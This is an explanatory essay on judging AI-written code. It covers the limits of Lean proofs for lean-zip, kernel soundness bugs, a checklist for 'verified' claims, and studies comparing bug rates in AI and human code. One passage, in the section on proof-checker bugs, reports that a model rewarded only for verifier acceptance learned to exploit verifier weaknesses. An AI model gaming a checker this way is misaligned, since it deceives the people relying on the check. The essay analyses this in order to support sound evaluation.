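In February 2026, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, announced a striking example of AI-written verified software in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). With little human guidance, Claude had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The new version, lean-zip, passed the original library's tests. Claude also proved this theorem, shown here in simplified notation:

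> if *data* is smaller than 1 GB, then decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*

The theorem covers every file under that size and every compression level. The size limit came from how Claude built the proof. In a later version, which the Lean team presented in June, the caller sets the limit.

This is a strong result, but the theorem alone does not establish that lean-zip works as a compression library. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. Lean-zip's tests and additional proofs address this concern. A more important gap is that the theorem covers only data that lean-zip compressed, while a decompressor must also handle damaged and malicious files.

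The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip with such files. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then asked it to look for faults. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, executing the program 105,823,818 times, and used sanitizers to detect memory errors. It found no memory errors in the verified code but two serious faults elsewhere.

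The first was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. A 156-byte ZIP file could list the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits into 64 bits. Adding 24 wrapped the number round to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes but let the program read far more data into them, overwriting adjacent memory. Lean (2026) fixed this on 14 April, and the same request now causes an out-of-memory error.

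The second fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, the code that reads the list of files inside a ZIP archive. It tried to allocate as much memory as the size given in the file, without comparing that size with the file's actual length. A tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program stop with an out-of-memory error. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first.

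Both faults are runtime errors in a program advertised as proved correct, and neither was in the code that the proofs covered. No theorems had been proved about the archive parser, and the proofs assumed that the runtime was correct. The limits of what has been proved are easy to misjudge. The blog post's author first described the stripped-down program as "purely the verified code", although it still contained the parser.

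### Bugs in the proof checker

Lean proofs also depend on the kernel, the small program that checks every step. If the kernel has a soundness bug, it can accept a proof of a false statement. Any other statement follows from a false one, including that version C calculates the mean.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. The proof exploited a soundness bug in Lean's kernel. According to de Moura's analysis, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. Kumar intended the proof as a demonstration, and *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* notes that anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could find the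 trick.

Lean, Lean and Lean describe this bug and four others in release notes from July and August:

| Fixed in 2026 | Found by | What went wrong | What would have caught a false proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | a malicious program in the same process could deceive the kernel | comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs |
| 28 July | Ramana Kumar | the kernel left part of some data type definitions unchecked | an up-to-date version of nanoda |
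| 21 August | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | whether two terms counted as equal depended on earlier comparisons | nanoda |
| 21 August | the same | the kernel accepted a badly formed term | probably lean4lean, another checker, but not nanoda |
| 21 August | the same | a 32-bit counter overflowed on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | checkers that do not use Lean's runtime |

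The 10 August release fixed three more soundness bugs, one of which could also let a false proof pass comparator, according to Lean. The September release added further checks to the kernel.

A proof can also depend on more than the kernel. Lean's `native_decide` command runs compiled code and accepts the answer as part of a proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a text function whose compiled version gave a different result from its logical definition. The researchers used this contradiction, not a kernel error, to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean can list the axioms (unproved assumptions) behind any theorem, and the list for this one showed that the proof relied on the compiler.

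Nobody is likely to trigger these kernel bugs by accident. According to the Lean project, the three from August need deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly for proofs from an untrusted source. An evaluator should treat an AI coding tool as an untrusted source. People directed the models that found these bugs, but Tan's experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit weaknesses when it is rewarded only for getting the verifier to accept its output.

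### A checklist for "verified" code

Anyone who reads that a program is verified can ask about four things.

| | What to find out | How to check | lean-zip, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Theorem** | What exactly does the proof establish, and who wrote the specification? | Submit some wrong programs and see whether the verifier rejects them. | Decompressing data that lean-zip compressed returns the original. |
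| **Coverage** | Which parts of the delivered program does the theorem cover? | List every file and function without a theorem, starting with those that read outside data. | The compression and decompression code, but not the archive parser. |
| **Assumptions** | What must be true for the theorem to apply? | Check that callers meet the preconditions, search for skipped proofs and list the axioms. | The data is smaller than 1 GB, and enough memory is available. |
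| **Trusted components** | Which software and hardware has to work correctly? | Record the versions and recheck the proof with an independent checker. | Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime, the operating system and the hardware. |

The evaluator should also run the finished program on hidden tests and fuzz it, since both can reveal faults that the proof doesn't cover. If the contract doesn't limit time and memory use, the evaluator has to measure them separately.

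A vendor can include the answers in the claim. For the mean function, the vendor might replace "verified" with this statement: "For every non-empty list of whole numbers, `Mean` finishes and returns the exact mean. We wrote the contract by hand. The proof covers `Mean` but not the code that reads the list from a file. It assumes enough memory and relies on the stated versions of Dafny's verifier, compiler and runtime."

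## Comparing AI and human programmers on the same tasks

A vendor with no proof to offer may instead claim that its tool writes better code than the average human. Whether that is true can depend on which average the vendor uses, and the claim means little if the people and the tool worked under different conditions.

### Which average?

Imagine a project to which five programmers submitted 100 changes in a year.

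| Programmer | Changes | Faulty changes | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Ben | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Carla | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Dev | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Eva | 5 | 2 | 40% |

The average programmer has a fault rate of 24%, the mean of the five rates in the last column. The average contribution has a rate of 12% (12 of 100), because Ana writes most of the changes and has the lowest rate. If reviewers reject 20 changes, including eight faulty ones, then four of the remaining 80 are faulty, and the average accepted contribution has a rate of 5%.

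An AI tool with faults in 8% of its changes is better than the average programmer and the average contribution, but worse than the average accepted contribution. An evaluator should compare the tool's code with everything people submit if reviewers will check it like any other submission, but with human code that passed review if it will go into use unreviewed. Even passing review is a loose standard, since maintainers in METR's study accepted only about 68% of human patches that their own projects had merged, and some faults come to light only after a merge.

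The mean can also depend on very few changes. Suppose the 12 faulty changes contain 40 defects, 20 of them in one large change. The mean is 0.4 defects per change, but the median is zero because 88 changes have none. Without the large change, the mean falls to about 0.2. A tool with a mean of 0.3 would therefore have a lower mean than the human programmers only if the sample included that change.

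### Better than a person and still wrong

If a tool gets 8% of its functions wrong and people get 12% wrong, the tool makes a third fewer errors. But a program that needs 20 such functions to be right would have only about a 19% chance of working with the tool's functions and an 8% chance with human-written ones, assuming that the errors are independent.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems from leading programming contests and rated them on the same scale as human contestants. OpenAI's o4-mini-high ranked in the top 1.5% of contestants. It solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones.

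An evaluator also needs enough tasks to tell a failure rate of 8% from one of 12%. If the tool and the people work on different tasks, each side needs about 880 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same tasks for both can reduce that number, because tasks on which both succeed or both fail don't favour either side. For example, if the tool fails 24 of 300 shared tasks and the people fail 36, including 18 that the tool also fails, then the tool alone fails 6 and the people alone fail 18. Two equally good sides would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. If the same failure counts came from two separate sets of 300 tasks, equally good sides would produce a difference at least this large about 10% of the time.

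### What has to be equal

| Condition | How the comparison can go wrong | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Task | People get the difficult changes and the tool gets the routine ones. | Choose the tasks first, then give both sides the same ones. |
| Information | The programmer knows the project, but the tool sees only a short description. | Give both the same code, documents and answers to questions. |
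| Time | People have an afternoon, but the tool has no limit. | Set limits in advance and report the time and cost of each side. |
| Tools | Only one side can compile and run its code. | Allow both sides to run code, or neither. |
| Chances to revise | The evaluator counts the tool's best attempt out of ten but a person's only attempt. | Allow the same number of submissions and the same feedback. |
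| Check | Hidden tests judge the tool, but a colleague's approval is enough for a person. | Apply the same tests and reviews, without telling reviewers who wrote the code. |

Revision and tools alone can change a result completely. On the contest scale, a programmer with rating *r* solves a problem of difficulty *d* with this probability:

> 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *r*)/400))

With one attempt per problem and no tools, o4-mini at medium reasoning effort had a rating of 1793. With ten attempts, its rating rose to 2334. On a problem of difficulty 2334, this means its chance of success rose from about 4% to 50%. OpenAI had reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and a terminal for running code. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the terminal explains most of the gap between 2334 and 2719.

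A test with equal conditions may still be unrealistic. Without a terminal, o4-mini-high made unusually many compile errors, perhaps because it had learned in training to rely on a compiler to find them. A customer who will use the tool with a compiler needs a test that provides one, and the human programmers in that test should also have their usual tools, even if these differ from the AI's.

Comparisons can also mislead if better programmers choose one tool or one kind of task, and random assignment prevents this. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The same design could compare people with and without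 an AI tool.

### Human functions and their AI versions

The largest comparison on shared tasks is *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), which covers 787,562 human-written functions from about 34,000 open-source projects. The study had three AI models write their own version of each function in Python, Java or C. The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model, which was GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20b for C. All of them are well behind current models.

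The AI code was about half as long as the human code. Human functions averaged 13 lines in Python, 14 in Java and 26 in C, while the AI versions averaged 7, 8 and 11. Improta and colleagues think the models left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks, but did not test whether the shorter functions did the same job.

The study compared models and human programmers on the same tasks, but they had different information. A model received only the function's description and its signature, the line that gives the function's name and parameters. The human author also knew the rest of the project and may have revised the function over years as users reported problems. For example, if a revision added a check for an empty file and the description did not mention it, the model's input would not have shown that the check was necessary.

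The researchers then ran static analysers, programs that search code for suspicious patterns without executing it. They used one analyser per language to look for defects, and Semgrep to look for security weaknesses. The table shows the share of functions with at least one warning.

| | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect warning, Python | 55.5% | 38.7% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
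| Defect warning, Java | 34.3% | 35.3% | 69.9% | 27.2% |
| Defect warning, C | 45.9% | 42.4% | 49.3% | 46.0% |
| Security warning, Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Security warning, Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| Security warning, C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

How AI and human code rank on defects depends on the model and the language. Qwen2.5-Coder had the highest defect rate in Python and the lowest in Java, so these results don't show that AI code generally has more or fewer defects than human code.

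The kinds of defect differ more consistently. Human Java code drew many warnings about complicated control flow, which is typical of programs that have grown over time. AI code more often had unused parameters. In C, the human functions drew 17,435 warnings about unused parameters and DeepSeek-Coder's drew 87,606. Part of this gap may exist because the models had to accept parameters that someone else had chosen, sometimes for reasons the description did not give.

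### A warning is not a failure

These percentages are not failure rates, because a warning may be about something harmless, such as an unused parameter. Almost half of the warnings about human Python code concerned a single convention. An underscore at the start of a name marks it as internal to a class, and the analyser flags other code that uses it. Programmers often use internal names this way deliberately. Without these 202,259 warnings, the human total falls from 429,247 to about 227,000, below the totals for DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder.

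An analyser can also miss a function that is plainly wrong. Version C of the mean function, which divides by the length plus one, would probably draw no warning, because the formula is legal and uses the function's only parameter. Improta and colleagues state that they did not measure functional correctness, because no tests exist for the nearly 800,000 functions they took from ordinary projects. They also did not run the functions to check for crashes. Their study therefore compares patterns in the code and cannot show whether people or models write more working programs.

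### Why the security result reverses in C

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), an earlier version of the study, covered only Python and Java and concluded that AI code contained more high-risk vulnerabilities than human code. The findings changed when the later version added C.

In C, the human functions had the most security warnings (58,061, compared with 36,973 to 49,907 for the models). They also had the most high-severity warnings, with 13,565 compared with 5,941 for gpt-oss-20b and 11,491 for DeepSeek-Coder. Most of the warnings for human code were about buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. The models' code had fewer of these but more warnings about race conditions, where the result depends on the order in which two operations run. But the share of functions with a warning was still slightly higher for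 two of the three models than for people.

Length explains part of the reversal, since longer code has more places for a warning. The average lengths imply about 7.8 security warnings per 1,000 lines of human C code and 11.8 for gpt-oss-20b, so the human code does better per line. The gpt-oss-20b code still has fewer high-severity warnings, but the difference shrinks from 56% per function to about 20% per line. Counting per function is fairer if the short functions do the same job as the long ones, but counting per line is fairer if they do only half of it. It isn't possible to tell from the study which is the case.

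Failed outputs also lower the count for some models. About 16% of Qwen2.5-Coder's C outputs were empty or invalid, compared with 4% of the human functions, and Semgrep cannot find weaknesses in code it can't parse. An empty answer would fail any test of correctness, but here it counts as a function without a security warning.

### Claude Opus 4.8 on issue-prone tasks

Improta and colleagues also built a benchmark, CQBench, from 27,346 of the tasks. For each task, code from at least two of the original models had to trigger three or more warnings per model, with at least one type of warning in common. The researchers then gave 600 of these tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, a model released in May 2026, with one attempt at each.

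| Share of tasks with a warning | Python: human / Claude | Java: human / Claude | C: human / Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any defect | 62.0% / 63.0% | 57.5% / 64.5% | 72.0% / 68.5% |
| Any security weakness | 15.5% / 28.0% | 12.5% / 16.0% | 40.0% / 46.5% |
| High-severity security weakness | 1.5% / 7.5% | 2.5% / 2.5% | 15.0% / 14.0% |

Claude's functions were almost as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and 79% as long in C, so the finding that AI code is half as long does not hold for this newer model. Claude's code had 933 defect warnings in total, close to the 947 in the human code. The clearest difference was in Python security, where more of Claude's functions than human functions had warnings, and more had severe ones. The difference in how many functions had any security weakness was of borderline statistical significance in C and not significant in Java.

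These rates are a poor guide to ordinary tasks. The human functions drew more warnings here than in the full collection (57.5% of Java functions had warnings, compared with 34.3%). The selection may also favour the human programmers, because the researchers picked tasks on which AI versions had drawn warnings but set no such condition for the human versions. A new model with the same tendencies as the older ones would therefore compare less well with people here than on a random sample.

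### How people and a model fail in contests

Contest verdicts can separate crashes from wrong answers, which static warnings cannot do. For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, programming olympiad medallists examined 125 failed submissions by OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 by people with similar ratings. They recorded the judge's verdict on each submission and whether it failed because of a wrong idea or a mistake in coding it.

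o3-mini had almost no runtime errors. It made 25 fewer mistakes in implementation logic than the human programmers, but 34 more in algorithm logic. Only the human submissions had initialization or input/output format errors. An evaluator who counted only runtime errors would have rated o3-mini well above the human programmers, although their overall results were about the same.

The comparison uses 125 failures from each side, so it shows how they failed but not how often. The conditions were also unequal, because the people could compile their programs and test them on the sample inputs printed with each problem, and o3-mini could not. o3-mini had 45 more submissions that failed on those samples than the people did. Zheng and colleagues expect models with a terminal to make far fewer such mistakes.

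The study is now mainly of historical interest because o3-mini came out in January 2025, and GPT-5.5 has since solved almost all of the contest problems in *VeriContest*, which are mostly easier. GPT-5.5's controller programs also failed only by producing wrong outputs, never with runtime errors, but that test did not include human programmers.

### Timing people on set tasks

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's evaluations of public models in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would probably take people far longer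 than the original ones. A model still fails about half of the tasks at its time horizon, and the measure does not separate crashes from wrong results.

The human times used in this measurement are less reliable than they look. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), contractors supplied the human times for the original time horizons, and most of the tasks took them eight hours or less. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR more often had to guess the human time for the longest tasks. She cites an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

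METR's human times also leave out failed attempts. Suppose ten people try a task, six finish in an average of four hours, and four give up after eight. METR would use four hours, but the group spent 56 hours in total, or about 9.3 hours per success. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly affects how fast they double. METR may also have assigned stronger programmers to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical programmer.

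The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI models. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the time people need.

The models did less well on tasks where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Results on automatically checked programming tasks therefore do not show how a tool compares with people at deciding what a program should do or how to test it.

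## Comparing AI and human contributions in real projects

Open-source projects record every change, so researchers can check which AI-written and human-written changes needed repair after a project adopted them. Timed tasks and contests cannot show this. Some studies trace slightly fewer bugs to AI changes than to human ones, while others find that AI changes need clearly more repairs.

### Tracing a bug to the change that caused it

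The usual method is SZZ, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. It works backwards from repairs:

1. Find the commits that fixed a bug, usually by searching their messages for words such as "fix", "bug" or "crash".
2. List the lines that each fix deleted or replaced.
3. Look up which earlier commit last changed each of those lines. Git, the system that stores most project histories, has a command for this called `blame`. SZZ treats those earlier commits as the cause of the bug.

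One of the bugs that Liu and colleagues found shows how this works. In the open-source project Firecrawl, the coding agent Devin added a function call that looked like this, in shortened form:

```
response = await self.async_generate_llms_text(
    url,
    cache=cache,
)
```

The surrounding function had no variable called `cache`, so Python would raise an error whenever it reached this call. A maintainer removed the argument 42 days later, in a commit whose message began with "Fix". SZZ would find that commit by its keyword and correctly trace the deleted line to Devin's commit.

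Even in this simple case, SZZ could go wrong. The maintainer's message was about a different problem, a clash of field names, so the commit probably changed other lines as well, and SZZ would attribute the bug to whoever had last edited those lines. Devin's commit was also labelled as a fix, and some versions of SZZ never count a fix as the cause of another bug. swatiahuja1 points out in *We blamed 112,000 commits to find out If AI-written code is buggier* that this rule favours agents, because they do a large share of the fixing.

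SZZ also fails when a bug consists of missing code. In Intel's camera library librealsense, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant without defining it, which caused a runtime error. The fix three weeks later added the definition. An added line has no earlier author, so SZZ has nothing to trace. The same is true when a fix adds a missing input check to a function.

Keywords cause errors of their own. "Fix typo in the manual" counts as a bug fix, while "correct the invoice total" may not.

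Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, measured how accurately SZZ identifies these commits in the Linux kernel, whose developers often name the commit that introduced a bug when they fix it. On average, 49% of the commits SZZ identified had introduced the bug (precision), and SZZ found 60% of the commits that had (recall). Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.54. An AI agent that searched the history of the affected files reached an F1 of 0.81, but the comparisons of AI and human code described here do not use that agent.

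Wrongly flagging changes as the source of bugs tends to make real differences between AI and human contributions look smaller. Suppose SZZ flags 100 of 1,000 human changes, 39 of them correctly. If AI changes caused 50% more bugs and the number of wrongly flagged changes stayed the same, SZZ would flag about 120 of 1,000 AI changes, so the 50% difference would look like 20%.

Finally, SZZ can detect a bug only after somebody has fixed it. Suppose people find and fix half of the remaining bugs every 90 days. SZZ could then detect half of a change's bugs after 90 days and 94% after 360 days. AI code merged three months ago would seem to have just over half as many bugs as human code merged a year ago, even if both had the same number.

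### Fewer bugs traced to AI changes

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by five agents with 2,275 by people from the same Python projects and periods. They divided each project's use of agents into four stages. In every stage, SZZ identified a smaller share of the agents' pull requests as introducing bugs, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last stage (*p* = 0.021), where it was very small. With four tests, there is about a 19% chance that at least one would look significant even if no difference existed, so this result is better read as no clear difference than as an advantage for AI.

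The researchers used a version of SZZ that had 39% precision and 67% recall in an earlier test by other researchers, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The share of agent pull requests with a traced bug fell between the second and third stages. The researchers suggest that agents and reviewers may have improved, but people had also had less time to find bugs in the later changes.

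*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of AI agents. It compared bugs using a rougher version of SZZ, which checked whether the previous commit to the same file before each human bug fix came from an agent. The share of fixes that followed an agent's commit was then divided by the agent's share of all commits in the project. For example, an agent that writes 30% of the commits but comes directly before only 10% of the human fixes has a ratio of 0.33. Claude Code's ratio was also 0.33, while the open-source agents OpenHands and Aider had ratios of 0.38 and 0.56.

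Khosravani and Mockus call these ratios the weakest of their quality measures because between 15% and 46% of the later commits were missing from their data, so the commit that seems to come just before a fix may not be the real predecessor. They checked the method against line-by-line SZZ on 357 cases, and the two agreed 99% of the time on whether the author was an AI or a person. But one method attributed only about seven of those cases to AI and the other about four, so answering "human" every time would have scored almost as well.

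The researchers also found that projects reverted, or completely undid, 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits, but reverted OpenHands' commits more often than human ones (1.38% versus 1.03%).

### More repairs after the merge

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) uses the same collection of agent pull requests as Mazloomzadeh and colleagues but reaches the opposite conclusion. It covers more languages and only the more popular projects, following 6,774 merged pull requests by the same five agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects and period. The researchers linked each merge to possible follow-up fixes, then had human annotators and a language model check every link, rather than relying on keywords and `blame`. The model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

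The odds that a merged pull request needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people. If 10% of the human pull requests needed one, for example, about 15% of the agents' would. Of the fixes to agents' code, 69.6% came from the same agent that wrote the original change.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked each new line of code in 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026 until a later commit changed or removed it, or until the study ended. They classified those later commits by purpose. Their statistical method accounts for lines that they could observe only briefly, which reduces the problem that recent code has had less time to be changed.

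People and agents reworked AI-written and human-written lines at similar overall rates, but the rate of corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) was 46% higher for AI-written lines. Months with a larger share of AI code tended to precede months with more corrective work, including work by human developers.

This method shares some of SZZ's weaknesses. A line that disappears during a bug fix may not have been faulty, and a fix that only adds code changes no existing line. One large fix can also count hundreds of times.

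In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) examined about 110,000 pull requests and found that developers reworked agents' code more than human code within three weeks of a commit. This does not necessarily mean the agents' code was faulty, because in a new project much of that rework may be the next stage of development.

### Issues at review and issues that remain

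CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) counts problems in pull requests rather than later repairs. The company analysed 320 pull requests with signs of AI authorship and 150 without, and found an average of 10.83 issues per pull request in the AI group and 6.45 in the human group. Logic and correctness issues were 75% more common in the AI group, and readability issues were more than three times as common.

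CodeRabbit sells an AI code review tool, and its report recommends such tools, so the company benefits from a finding that AI code needs more review. The company also used its own classification of issues. Many of the issues concern naming, formatting or readability, so the total is not a count of bugs. A few pull requests with very many issues also raised the AI average.

Liu and colleagues followed warnings from automatic code checkers about AI-written commits. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project. The share was similar for issues more than nine months old (22.8%) and those less than three months old (21.3%). If developers removed issues steadily, fewer of the old ones should remain, so most removals probably happen early. An issue also counted as removed if somebody deleted or rewrote the file for another reason.

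Liu and colleagues left out a human comparison group. Developers can use AI without leaving a trace, so the researchers saw no reliable way to assemble a set of purely human commits.

### Why the results can all be right

The comparisons with human code measure different events in different units.

| | What it counts | Unit | AI compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | pull requests that SZZ links to a later bug | merged pull request | about equal or slightly lower |
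| Khosravani and Mockus | human bug fixes that directly follow an AI commit to the file | bug fix | 0.33 to 0.56 times the expected share |
| *Who Finishes the Job?* | merges that needed a checked follow-up fix | merged pull request | 1.62 times the odds |
| Xia and Miller | lines that a corrective commit changes or removes | line | 46% higher rate |
| CodeRabbit | issues in a proposed change | pull request | 1.68 times as many |

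Review can remove a difference between AI and human changes before the code enters the project. Suppose an AI change arrives with ten issues and a human change with six. If reviewers have eight corrected in the AI change and four in the human one, both enter the project with two. Consistent with this explanation, Xia and Miller found that projects that merged more changes without review had more maintenance of AI code, about 6% more for each ten-percentage-point increase in the unreviewed share. These projects may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that review made the difference.

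The result can also depend heavily on whose repairs a study counts. Khosravani and Mockus counted only fixes by people, but agents may do most of the repairs to their own code. In the project where an agent writes 30% of the commits, 10 of 100 human fixes follow its commits. If those 10 are only 30% of all repairs to the agent's code, agents made another 23. Then 33 of 123 fixes follow an AI commit, and the ratio of the agent's share of fixes to its share of commits rises from 0.33 to about 0.9. Including agents' repairs to human code would lower the ratio again.

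Agents and people also get different tasks. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents mostly did repetitive, well-defined work such as documentation, which seldom causes bugs. They matched the projects and periods but not the tasks, so agents could have the same bug rate as people and still do worse on comparable work. The mix of tasks also depends on whether researchers examine pull requests or direct commits. New features made up 45% of Devin's classified pull requests but only 21% of its direct commits, while fixes made up 27% and 46%, respectively. The projects differ as well. In Popescu and colleagues' sample, 75.3% of the pull requests by OpenAI's Codex were in repositories with no GitHub stars, compared with 40.5% of the human ones.

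Comparisons between AI and human code are less accurate when some AI contributions are unlabelled. Researchers often identify AI agents' work by the agents' accounts, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 28,154 of at least 850,157 Claude Code commits this way, or 3.3%. A study that relied on those accounts would count the rest as human. If AI changes had twice as many bugs on average as human changes, but 30% of the changes counted as human were made by AI, the labelled AI changes would appear to have only about 1.5 times as many. This mixing makes the two groups look more alike, but it cannot reverse the result unless unlabelled AI changes are much worse or better than labelled ones.

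The evidence that merged AI changes need more repairs than human ones is stronger than the evidence that they need fewer. *Who Finishes the Job?* checked its links between changes and fixes, and Xia and Miller allowed for unequal follow-up, while the lower figures depend on cruder tracing of fixes. But more repairs may not mean more bugs, because an agent can send a follow-up fix within minutes for a small fault that a person might leave alone. Most of the data comes from agents of 2025 and early 2026, so the size of the difference may have changed.

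### Defects per pull request and per line

Suppose an evaluator examines ten AI pull requests and ten human ones.

| | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 10 | 10 |
| Lines of code | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Defects | 10 | 6 |
| Defects per pull request | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Defects per 1,000 lines | 5 | 6 |

The AI changes have 67% more defects per pull request but 17% fewer per line. Which rate is fairer depends on whether the longer code does more, as with the C functions that Improta and colleagues compared. There are also too few defects to tell whether AI or human changes are more prone to them. If AI and human pull requests were equally likely to contain defects, 16 defects would split ten to six or more unevenly about 45% of the time.

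The ratio per pull request in this example is almost the same as CodeRabbit's. If the AI pull requests in CodeRabbit's sample were about 1.7 times as long as the human ones, they would have had no more issues per line than the human ones. Differences in length can be much larger. In Popescu and colleagues' sample, the median pull request changed 376 lines for Claude Code and about 60 for people, although Codex's pull requests were smaller than the human ones.

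swatiahuja1's post reports an analysis that adjusts for the size of each change, using 112,382 commits from 28 repositories. The odds that a commit introduced a bug were 0.57 times the human odds for agents working under a developer's direction, and 0.75 times for more independent ones. Adjusting for size answers a different question from a count per task. If an agent writes 200 lines where 100 would do, the adjustment excuses the bugs in the unnecessary lines.

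Counting issues instead of commits can also mislead by making errors seem more widespread than they are. Liu and colleagues found 28,931 correctness issues in about 302,600 commits, roughly one issue for every ten commits, but only 1,650 commits (0.5%) contained any.

### Crashes and wrong results in project histories

None of these studies compares AI and human code separately on crashes and on wrong results. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues searched for keywords including "crash", "fail" and "bug", but they grouped together all commits that matched any of the keywords. Xia and Miller separate bug fixes from security fixes and reverts, but they don't separate crashes from wrong results. CodeRabbit's category for logic and correctness describes the fault in the code, not what happens when the code runs.

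Liu and colleagues' "correctness issues" are mostly potential crashes. Undefined names, like `cache` in the Firecrawl example, make up 82% of them.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) comes closer to detecting silent failures. It examines changes that coding agents made to speed up programs. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine either produced no significant speedup or slowed the main workload. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. A change meant only to improve speed should normally leave the results the same, so some of these differences may be wrong results that nobody has noticed.

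Project histories probably understate silent failures, because a bug is counted only if someone notices and fixes it. If AI code had fewer crashes but more wrong results than human code, a study based on repairs would overstate the quality of the AI code.

### A study that would separate them

A better study would take tasks from several projects' ordinary work lists and randomly assign each one to an agent or a developer before any code is written. If random assignment is impossible, the researchers could match tasks by project, type, affected part of the program and estimated difficulty. They would have to estimate difficulty in advance, since the length of the finished code depends on who wrote it. Developers would record any use of AI as they work, so researchers wouldn't have to guess it from account names later.

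Both groups would go through the same tests and review. The researchers would follow every change for the same period, say 180 days after the merge, and count all repairs, whether a person or an agent made them. Two reviewers who did not know who wrote the code would confirm each defect and identify the change that caused it, even when the defect was missing code. An agent like Risse and Böhme's could suggest which changes to check.

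To classify a defect, the reviewers would run the version from before the repair on an input that triggers the fault.

| What happens | Class |
|---|---|
| The program stops with an uncaught error, runs out of memory or never finishes | loud |
| The program reports an error where the specification requires a result | loud |
| The program finishes with a wrong result, or reports success without doing the work | silent |
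| A handler catches an error and returns an ordinary-looking wrong value | silent |
| The result is right, but the code is hard to read or maintain | not a functional defect |

Bug reports would still miss many silent failures. At the end of the 180 days, the researchers would therefore test all the changes on new inputs, compare the outputs with expected results from an independent source, and put the same effort into testing each group.

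If 4% of human changes contained a silent failure, the study would need about 550 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 8% among AI changes. It would need about 6,700 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rate of 5%.

The following results are invented, for 700 tasks in each group:

| Defects | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | 35 | 56 |
| Silent | 56 | 28 |
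| **Total** | **91** | **84** |

A study that counted only total defects would report 8% more in the AI changes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Separate counts would show that the AI changes had far fewer loud failures but twice as many silent ones.
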